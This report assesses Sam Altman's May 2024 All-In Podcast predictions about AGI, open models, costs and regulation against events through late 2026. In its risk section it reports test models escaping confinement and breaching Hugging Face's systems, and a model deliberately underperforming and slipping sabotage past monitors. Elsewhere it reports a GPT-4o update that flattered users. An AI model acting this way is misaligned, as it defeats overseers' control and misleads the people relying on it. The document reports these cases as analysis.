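# Sam Altman's May 2024 All-In Podcast interview: what he predicted about AGI and regulation, and what happened

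## The interview and the situation in May 2024

On 10 May 2024 the All-In Podcast, a weekly American show about technology, business and politics, released an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The episode, *In conversation with Sam Altman* (2024), runs for an hour and 43 minutes, and Altman appears for roughly the first hour. He talked about OpenAI's next model, rival models that anyone can download, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and an international agency to test the most powerful systems. The four hosts, all technology investors, disputed parts of what he said.

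Altman gave no date for AGI in the interview, and he proposed safety testing rather than a licensing scheme for AI models. People who paraphrase the interview often add both a date and licensing. Nobody in the conversation defined AGI. Since Altman brought it up as OpenAI's mission, the natural way to read him is by the company's definition, which is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

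### The people and the terms

The All-In Podcast bills its hosts as "industry veterans, degenerate gamblers & besties". Jason Calacanis, who leads the conversation, was an early investor in Uber. Chamath Palihapitiya, an early Facebook executive, runs the investment firm Social Capital. David Sacks worked at PayPal and co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures; in December 2024 Donald Trump picked him to advise the White House on AI. David Friedberg worked at Google before starting and funding companies, many in biology and farming. All four make money when young technology companies do well, so they had a stake in whether startups could get good models cheaply and release products without government permission. Calacanis mentioned that the hosts invest in startups when he raised the burden of regulation on them.

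The hosts were also on friendly terms with Altman. Calacanis had first met him almost 20 years earlier, when Altman was working on a mobile app called Loopt, and both men were in the first group of "scouts" whom the venture firm Sequoia gave small sums to invest. The interview ended with poker stories. Still, the hosts told listeners after Altman left that guests do not see questions beforehand, edit the transcript or rule out any subject. The hosts skipped Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because they expected Altman to answer "no comment".

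Some of Altman's vagueness about products was probably commercial discretion. As he signed off, he offered to come back after OpenAI's next major launch, when he could "talk more directly". A listener can't easily tell such discretion from real uncertainty.

This report takes Altman's wording from two transcripts, both produced by speech-recognition software. *In conversation with Sam Altman* has timestamps but no speaker names. The version listed as All-In Podcast's *In conversation with Sam Altman* labels the speakers but sometimes attributes words to the wrong one. For example, Altman's remark that he and the designer Jony Ive had been "discussing ideas" for a device appears under Palihapitiya's label. Differences between the transcripts can be resolved only by checking the recording.

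### Where things stood

OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Training such a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself and sold access. Free ChatGPT users got a weaker model. Altman said this made him sad and that cost was the obstacle to offering them GPT-4.

GPT-4 was still one of the most capable models in existence, but Altman had already begun to downplay it. In March, Fortune (2024) quoted his prediction that people would soon look back at GPT-4 "like we look back at GPT-3 now". The same month, The Decoder's *GPT-5, reportedly coming this summer, is "materially better" than GPT-4* repeated a claim by two anonymous Business Insider sources that GPT-5 would arrive that summer. Sacks opened the interview with this rumour, but GPT-5 came out a year later than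 the sources had claimed.

Three weeks before the episode came out, Meta had released Llama 3, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Meta (2024) called it "the most capable openly available LLM to date". Llama 3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. The speakers say "open source", which strictly requires more, such as the training code and enough information about the data to rebuild the model. *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model* (Goldman, 2024) described the release as a bid to keep Meta at the top of the open-source competition. Sacks told Altman that Llama 3 was already "in the ballpark" of GPT-4.

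The EU had approved its AI Act in March 2024, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the year before, and California lawmakers were considering more than 30 AI bills, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says an international agency should monitor the 'most powerful'* (2024). The California bill that mattered most to developers of frontier models was SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Nobody on the podcast named it, but Friedberg most likely meant SB 1047 when he asked about "California's new proposed regulations".

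OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he had the job back within five days. The following month, he told the comedian Trevor Noah in an interview that he was "still a little bit in shock" (Mollman, 2023). In May, he told the All-In hosts that he disagreed with what the board members did but had "never once doubted their integrity".

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, gave a less generous account later in May. She said that the directors had reached the point where they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", and that the board had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, as Fortune (2024) reported. This history matters for how far to trust what Altman told the hosts about OpenAI's intentions, for which they had no other source, but it doesn't make his forecasts about AI better or worse. He also told them he held no equity in OpenAI and wished he had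 taken some, if only to stop people guessing at his motives.

### What Altman expected and what the hosts feared

Altman expected AI to improve gradually. He played down the numbered jumps from one GPT to the next and described a system that "just gets better and better". He also expected OpenAI to have competitors, with some people preferring one company's AI and some another's, as with iPhones and Android phones. He called intelligence an "emergent property of matter", though he said he didn't believe this literally, and thought other people were bound to work it out too. In his view, AI still lacked reasoning. Today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were not yet on sale. Altman thought AGI was "unavoidable" and "tremendously beneficial", though he granted that much of the world was afraid of it.

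Altman worried that later models could cause a catastrophe, though he had no such fear of a model at GPT-4's level. He was concerned about models able to design and deploy a bioweapon, and about models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with little or no human help. He wanted an international agency to make sure that somebody did "reasonable safety testing" on such systems, and he likened this to the oversight of nuclear weapons. He had been more specific on another occasion, when HKS Student Review, a student publication at Harvard's Kennedy School, quoted him on "something like an IAEA for advanced AI systems". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

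The hosts had more immediate concerns. Calacanis reminded Altman that OpenAI had first promised openness and then closed its models, citing danger, and said a cynic would call this "a capitalistic move". He also raised the charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the established companies it should restrain. He said that OpenAI, unlike startups, could afford to court politicians.

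Palihapitiya worried that people might not be able to build on open models at all. He gave the example of Devin, a closed AI programmer, and said that somebody had published a free imitation within weeks. Friedberg was the most pessimistic. He believed the bills in California and Washington would let officials inspect a company's code and weights and withhold approval for release, and he warned of something "almost like a dark ages".

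Altman and Friedberg disagreed less than this suggests. Altman agreed that there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there", disliked the idea of each state writing its own rules, and said he would be fine with an agency that exempted models trained on computers costing less than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. When he compared AI testing to the safety tests for certifying an airplane, Friedberg observed that this would mean checking a model's output rather than its internal workings, and asked how to make that happen. So they differed less over whether models should be tested for dangerous abilities before release than over whether a government with the power to test would stop there.

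Altman also said he was looking for a new kind of AI device, but did not think a cheaper phone was the answer. He said OpenAI was staying out of music for now, partly because he could not say where to draw the line on artists' rights. He suggested "universal basic compute" as a possibility. Instead of a cash income, everyone would get a share of a future GPT-7's computing power, which they could use, resell or give away.

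### How the press told it

The most serious headlines were about the agency. Business Insider led with it, as did Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations*, which also put the airline comparison in its headline. Other coverage focused on universal basic compute. Business Insider covered it in a separate story, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, and so did TechSpot, whose writer doubted that many people would welcome computing power in place of monthly cash. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, a digest from 12 May with long quotations, also mentioned the idea in its headline. None of these outlets led with AGI.

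Small omissions in Business Insider and Slashdot made Altman sound surer than he was. Just before he predicted dangerous systems in the "not super distant future", Altman said "I may be wrong about this" and called forward-looking statements "always dangerous to make". Business Insider started its quotation right after that caveat. Slashdot wrote of "this summer's launch" of the next ChatGPT as if it were settled, but when Sacks asked Altman to narrow down the date, Altman neither gave one nor promised that the model would be called GPT-5.

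### Plans, forecasts and proposals

Altman said the main thing he had learned was that it is hard to make confident statements "a couple of years in the future about where this is all going", and that he did not want to try. But in the same answer he said that there would "definitely" be no arms race for training data, and that he expected "lots of very capable models in the world".

It would be unfair to judge all of Altman's statements by one standard. Some were plans for OpenAI's own products, such as bringing technology at GPT-4's level to people who don't pay. OpenAI could carry out that plan by choosing to and doing the engineering. If it did, Altman deserves credit for being candid and his company for being competent, but he deserves little credit for foresight. Plans can also change for good reasons, and he said he expected OpenAI to change strategy "many more times".

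A forecast about the world is a harder test because it can be wrong whatever OpenAI does. Whether many organisations would end up with very capable models depended on Meta, Google, Chinese laboratories, chip supply and many other things outside Altman's control.

The international agency is a proposal rather than a plan or a forecast. Governments can adopt or reject it, and a rejection doesn't show that the idea was bad. But Altman based the proposal on a forecast that frontier systems capable of "significant global harm" would arrive sooner than "decades and decades from now". Events can confirm or refute that forecast even if no government acts on the proposal.

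How checkable each of these statements is depends on whether Altman gave a date, whether he gave a threshold (some way to tell that the thing had happened), and how heavily he hedged. Most of what he said in the hour lacked a clear date. A minor exception was his comment on a long study of universal basic income that he had backed, which by TechSpot's account paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. He said the results would "come out very soon", which was a plan with a rough date, an obvious threshold and no hedge. The prediction was easy to make, and it had proved right by 26 July, eleven weeks later, when the All-In Podcast listed the study among its topics.

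His case against writing detailed AI rules into law is harder to judge. He said, "In 12 months it will all be written wrong", which gives a firm date without hedging, but he didn't say how wrong a law would have to be. A supporter and a critic could look at the same statute a year later and each claim to have been right. His remark that AGI is unavoidable is even weaker as a prediction because, without a date, it could remain unresolved indefinitely. A week before the episode, Hetzner (2024) had described him as refusing to predict how long AGI would take, and none of the four hosts asked him to name a year.

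## The next GPT model and how soon AGI would come

Altman would not tell the hosts when OpenAI's next model was coming, and he doubted it would be called GPT-5. OpenAI released it three days later as GPT-4o.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o to free users as well as subscribers, with a cap on how much they could use it. Altman had told the hosts of his regret about free users only days before, so he almost certainly knew about this plan and was keeping quiet about it. Listeners who took him at his word were misled, but only for a weekend.

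The gap he regretted between free and paying users has since reopened with newer models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu accounts as getting OpenAI's newest models on 17 November 2026, and doesn't mention free users. Altman also told the hosts that OpenAI ran no adverts, but the company began testing them in February 2026, and the free service now has them.

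He also promised shorter delays. One host compared talking to ChatGPT with using a CB radio, and Altman agreed that the voice feature was "so clunky right now". By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o could answer speech in about a third of a second on average, compared with more than five seconds for the GPT-4 voice mode. Subscribers had to wait until the autumn for the new voice mode.

Altman thought AI was missing reasoning ability "across the board". OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in preview on 12 September 2024, four months after the interview. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train such models to write out a long internal "chain of thought" before they answer, try different strategies and catch their own mistakes.

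Altman had inside knowledge here too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), he predicted "a new paradigm" for slower thinking and said OpenAI was working on reasoning but hadn't "cracked the code yet".

His riskier prediction was that reasoning would generalise. Friedberg asked whether each science would need its own specialised model, as protein structure had needed AlphaFold. Altman suspected that a system with general reasoning could move into new fields much as people do, though he called this "an intuition and a hope". That prediction has held up well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model, in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers and set new records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. Axios' *Labs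 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that, days later, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

### What GPT-4's ability costs now

Altman wanted to cut the cost of AI "really, really dramatically" but refused to say by when. One way to measure what happened is to price a job of a thousand requests, each with 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 1,000 of output. In May 2024, OpenAI charged developers $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, the newer, cheaper version of GPT-4. The job uses 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens, so it would have cost 3 × $10 + 1 × $30 = $60.

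GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's current model for everyday work, costs $2 and $10 according to Rojas, so the same job would cost $16. Sol is far more capable than GPT-4, so GPT-4's ability now costs at most $16, at least 73% less than before. The true fall is probably much larger, because GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released ten weeks after the interview, would have done the job for $1.05. It scored 82% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against GPT-4's 86%.

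The table applies the same sum to other models. TestingCatalog gives the GPT-5.2 price and MindStudio the one for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 / $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 / $15 | $30 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $1.05 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 / $150 | $375 |
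| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | $19.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 / $50 | $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $64 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 / $10 | $16 |

The best model now costs about as much as the best model did in 2024. GPT-4.5 was an expensive exception. OpenAI made it much bigger without training it to reason, and stopped selling it to developers within five months of its release.

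List prices can make a model look cheaper or more expensive than it is. Users of reasoning models pay for thinking they never see, so a 1,000-token answer may cost several times the amount calculated from the table. But newer models often need fewer tokens. MindStudio cites measurements by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra used about a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks, roughly offsetting a price per token two and a half times as high. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on one evaluation at about a seventh of the cost, eleven weeks after Astra came out.

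So Altman was right that any fixed level of ability would get cheaper. He also looked forward to "intelligence too cheap to meter", but OpenAI still charges by the token.

### Smaller steps, but still steps

Altman's hope that AI would improve "fairly continuously" predated the May interview. In March he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI's goal was "not to have shock updates to the world", and that it seemed to be falling short of that goal. But he also predicted large jumps between models. In Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), published nine days before the All-In episode, he said GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter than GPT 4", and that GPT-6 could improve on GPT-5 by as much again.

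Both things happened. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after that. It also released smaller updates between the major models. GPT-5.2 came four months after GPT-5, and the last update, GPT-5.6, came about two months before Astra, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5 also partly matched Altman's description of a single system, since it chose automatically whether to answer at once or reason first.

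OpenAI still presents new models as big jumps, though, rather than as steady improvements to one system. Greg Brockman, its president, called Astra a "generational leap", and Axios reported that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing).

Altman also suggested that OpenAI might keep training the same model. The company still builds separate versions and tests each one, which makes it clearer when someone could decide against a release than it would be with a continually changing model. Altman didn't mention this advantage. Rojas reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped it after internal tests showed that it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards.

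Was gradual change "easier for society to adapt to", as Altman claimed? Two episodes bear on this, and they point in different directions.

By 2025 GPT-4o was the closest thing to the system Altman had described, because OpenAI kept updating it under the same name. An update on 25 April 2025 made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and admitted that its tests had missed the problem. This counts against Altman's claim, because a small change reached a huge number of people with no new version number to alert them. The update also did the opposite of what he had wanted, which was for an assistant to push back like a good senior employee and not behave like a "sycophant".

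Then in August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Users protested so loudly that Altman quickly restored the old model for subscribers. The abrupt switch went badly, but this is weak evidence for his view, because most of the protesters missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than struggling to cope with a more powerful AI. Some had grown attached to the old model.

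I think people mind having no say in a change more than they mind its size, but two episodes with one product can't establish that. They also don't test Altman's broader claim, which he had made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that institutions as well as people "need time to adapt". Nobody has tested what would have happened if OpenAI had worked in secret until GPT-6.

### AGI without a date

The closest *In conversation with Sam Altman* comes to a timescale for AGI is the phrase "not super distant future", which Altman used about systems capable of "significant global harm". Combining that phrase with his remark that AGI is unavoidable would produce a forecast he didn't make.

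In spring 2024, Altman was avoiding the question of when AGI would come on purpose. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he used to love speculating about it but now found the question "very poorly formed", because people meant such different things by AGI. He instead predicted that "by the end of this decade and possibly somewhat sooner" there would be "quite capable systems" that people would find remarkable, which set a date but hardly any threshold. When Fridman pressed him, he gave a better test, which was whether a system could "significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery". He also thought AGI should make the world economy feel materially different.

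At Stanford, the interviewer read Altman his own earlier definition of AGI, software as competent as a median human, and Altman called it "too loose". He said he had "given up on trying to give the AGI timeline". He could imagine AI having PhD-level ability in every field with no detectable change in global economic growth for years afterwards, and admitted he had not originally expected this.

Altman was less reticent about timing in the months that followed. In September 2024 he wrote in an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two or three, that puts it between 2030 and 2032. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. The same month he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally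 understood it", but he didn't specify which definition he meant.

When GPT-5 came out that August, he called it generally intelligent but said it lacked something important, because it did not keep learning after release. Continual learning, which was not among his 2024 tests for AGI, had become part of his definition. Shortly before Astra's launch in September 2026, he used another test. Axios quoted him as expecting the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

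Some of Altman's tests for AGI are related. Inventing things that matter is close to speeding up science, which he had proposed two and a half years earlier. But a cynic would say that he raises the standard when a model disappoints and lowers it when there is one to sell, and that is partly true.

OpenAI has been just as evasive about whether Astra qualifies as AGI. Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left it to users to decide, and closed his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, took OpenAI to mean that the model likely marks the onset of AGI. Android Authority noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the company wasn't officially calling the model AGI.

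The case for calling the model AGI is incomplete under OpenAI's own definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its output. The model can operate software very well, but it can't nurse a patient or wire a house, and whether it can still do "most" work depends on how you count. It does much better on Altman's science test, given its work in mathematics.

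Results on general puzzle-solving are also mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players must work out, Willison reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI had adapted to preserve the model's reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the standard setup. Even the lower score is very high for a test released in March 2026, but such a large gap makes it hard to tell what the model can do on its own.

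### Systems capable of global harm

Altman's forecast of danger was more specific than anything he said about AGI, because his examples (autonomous bioweapon design, escape and recursive self-improvement) set a threshold for what would count as dangerous. He started to say that GPT-4 posed no threat of any sort, then corrected himself and said it posed no "material threat".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, rates models by their dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open up new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is fairly close to Altman's "significant global harm".

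In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, where earlier models had rated High. It confirmed the rating when it released Astra, its first model rated Critical in any category. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Altman did not include cyberattacks among the examples he gave the hosts.

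The dangers Altman named have come closer but have not reached the top risk rating. Rojas reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both rate High for biological and chemical risk, which in the 2025 framework means giving a novice meaningful help towards a known threat. A model would rate Critical if it could make a biological weapon from start to finish without a person, which is nearer to what Altman described.

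GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released to outside users with a High rating for self-improvement. The 2025 framework compares High to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. According to Axios, OpenAI had already said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It also said that full recursive self-improvement was not happening. Still, Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models helped supervise in a significant way.

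In July 2026, about two years after Altman used the word "escape", OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has described the result as global harm.

Astra seems less inclined to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol but better able to hide it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors.

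If OpenAI's ratings are right, Altman's forecast about capability came true in under 28 months. But the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and sells the product. A frightening rating brings burdens such as delays and extra safeguards, but it also advertises the model as powerful.

Some people think the subject is overblown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, warned government ministers in September 2026 against fear-driven messaging. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* quotes him saying the worst outcome is "that you don't take advantage of it" and fall behind. Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, but he isn't dismissing the technology, since he was among those talking openly about the arrival of AGI that week.

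His side has better arguments than the one he gave. OpenAI has raised a false alarm before, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. Astra's test results are also less uniform than its rating suggests. Willison reports a perfect score on one benchmark for exploiting software flaws but only 42.4% on another. And no AI system has caused anything like the mass death or worldwide damage that Altman had in mind. He told Axios that things had "gone better than people thought".

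That last point is good evidence about the harm done so far with safeguards in place, but weak evidence about what the newest models could do without those safeguards, because the first model OpenAI rated Critical has been on the market for only three months.

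## Whether open models would catch up with OpenAI

OpenAI can keep safeguards around a model only while it alone holds the weights. The All-In hosts were more interested in whether keeping the weights private was good business. Sacks said Llama 3 was close to GPT-4, though not equal "in all dimensions", and asked how OpenAI could stay ahead of open source. Palihapitiya thought the free copy of Devin was almost as good as the original, and Calacanis asked whether money was the reason OpenAI had switched from open to closed.

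GPT-4 was 13 months old by then, so Sacks's comparison favored Llama 3. The Devin example is also weaker than it sounds, because Devin is software built around a model, and the copy still needed somebody's model to run on. The example does show that products are easy to copy, which counts against Altman's answer.

Altman answered that open and closed models both have "great roles". He said OpenAI had open-sourced some of its work and would open-source more. It was trying to build a "useful intelligence layer" for people, he said, and the smartest possible model was only part of that. He said of the model, "I think we will stay pretty far ahead", then changed "think" to "hope". Even with a lead, he said, OpenAI would need a great product at a great price, like any other business.

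Altman never quite answered Calacanis. He talked about the free version of ChatGPT, which explains why OpenAI gives away access but not why it keeps the model weights private. Calacanis had the stronger argument, because Altman himself thought GPT-4 posed no "material threat", yet OpenAI kept its weights private, so danger can't have been the whole reason.

After Altman left, Palihapitiya concluded that the models would "roughly all be the same" and that the money would be in the "scaffolding" around them, much as Amazon charges people to run free software on its computers. He presented this as his interpretation of Altman, but it goes further than Altman did in the interview, where he said he hoped to have a much better model than everyone else.

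### What OpenAI has opened

Almost 15 months after Altman promised to open more, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced the two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. They have 117 billion and 21 billion weights, respectively, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell them.

They are still not open source in the strict sense, because OpenAI kept the training data private, as is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the official definition requires.

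OpenAI said the larger model performed close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed reasoning models, and the smaller one level with the older o3-mini. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, rates the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, slightly lower. It gives it 141 points, compared with 142 for o3-mini and 147 for o4-mini, though the margins of error are wide enough for gpt-oss-120b to be level with o4-mini. GPT-5, which came out two days later, has 150 points, and the original GPT-4 has 126. So OpenAI openly released a model far better than the one the hosts had asked about, but kept its best model closed. According to Fortune (2025), Brockman called open models "complementary" to the company's other products.

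To test whether the release was dangerous, OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and found that the model still did not reach a High risk rating. A model that already rates High, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, would fail that test without any retraining. The risk of misuse is therefore a stronger reason to keep weights closed now than it was in 2024.

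Altman kept his promise, which was an easy one to keep, but OpenAI has done little with open models since. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the same models for sorting content by a written safety policy. When it presented its own chip in August 2026, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, it ran the year-old gpt-oss-120b on it. OpenAI describes none of the releases it lists for October and early November 2026 as open-weight.

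### How far ahead the closed models are

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI's summary of its work, *Open-weight models*, reports that R1 rivals o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

Altman called R1 impressive. In a Reddit question session on 31 January, he wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority. He also said OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years, scaling back the hope he had expressed on the podcast less than nine months earlier.

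R1 may have mattered more as a warning than as a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work, which is surely an overstatement. But they consider the open models of summer 2026 capable of many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

The usual way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index of many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

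Others have used different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and then a model from another Chinese developer, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, looked only at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

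| Measured by | Open model | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best available, average for January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General, some secret | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General, some secret | About 6 months |
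| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimated gap depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public exam of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a secret CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, but not towards one they have never seen. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before it had the results, so its estimate for V4 Pro is more believable than DeepSeek's.

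Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag also depends on how it treats ties. It counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If it required the open model to have the higher score, the estimated lag would be six months.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids this problem by measuring the time between a closed model passing a given score and an open model doing so. For o1 and R1, that was 4.3 months. But it's unclear whether to count that as the gap in September 2024, when o1 passed the score, or in January 2025, when R1 did, and the choice can change the trend.

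None of these methods covers models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap may be larger.

The gap isn't clearly closing, either. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly less than its current figure. For hacking, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* measured the gap in much the same way as Raschka and made the prediction in its title. On that date, Raschka's gap was 93 days.

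Models now improve a lot in three to eight months, so a lead of that length could count as "pretty far ahead". Epoch AI's average gap of eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months. Altman's hope has held up moderately well for closed models against open ones, which is the comparison the hosts asked about.

But Altman had hoped to be ahead of "the rest of the world", which includes closed rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Raschka's index, and the closed models that Kimi and Ergo matched were also Anthropic's.

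Open-model development has changed even more. Palihapitiya listed the well-funded developers as OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and perhaps one startup. Meta kept up for a while, and its largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, Meta's main model of April 2026, as available only through the company's own service.

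Chinese companies have replaced Meta as the leading makers of open models. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek made the top open models in these measurements, and Amazon made the best American one, Ergo. This may change. Alibaba, long a leading Chinese publisher of open models, did not release the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus this spring. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September 2026 that "a major US lab" had gone back to open weights over the summer, without naming it. If that lab was Meta, it has not regained the lead.

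### A model that fits on a phone

Altman told the hosts that he wanted an open model "as good as it can be" that would run on his phone. He said the technology wasn't quite there and he didn't know whether OpenAI would make one, "but someone will". Sacks wondered whether a small version of Llama 3 would fit.

A phone with 8 GB of memory can just about run the smallest Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights. Developers usually shrink a model for a phone by storing each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, which slightly lowers its quality. The weights then take up 4 GB, leaving the other 4 GB for the model's working memory and everything else the phone has to run.

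By the same calculation, gpt-oss-20b needs 10.5 GB for its weights, and OpenAI recommends 16 GB of memory. Altman announced that it runs on a phone, and Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*, agreed that a "powerful phone" could run it. Few phones have 16 GB, so the model is really suited to laptops. The iPhone 17 Pro, which came out the month after the model, has 12 GB.

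If GPT-4 is the standard, another company had already done what Altman wanted, and the prediction came true within seven weeks of the interview. Google released Gemma 2 9B in June 2024, and its weights take up 4.5 GB. Epoch AI scores it at 120, against 122 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 126 for the original. The two-point difference from the June 2023 version is well within the margin of error. A small model stores fewer facts than a large one, so GPT-4 would still have been the better choice for many questions.

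By 2026, models small enough to run on a phone were common. Google's Gemma 4 family, released that April, includes two. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, even without a signal, though this model is a much narrower tool than a chatbot.

The open models that come close to the frontier, however, are too large for almost anyone to run at home. Anyone may download Amazon Ergo, for example, but it has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would take up 550 GB at 4 bits each.

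### Whether the product matters more than the weights

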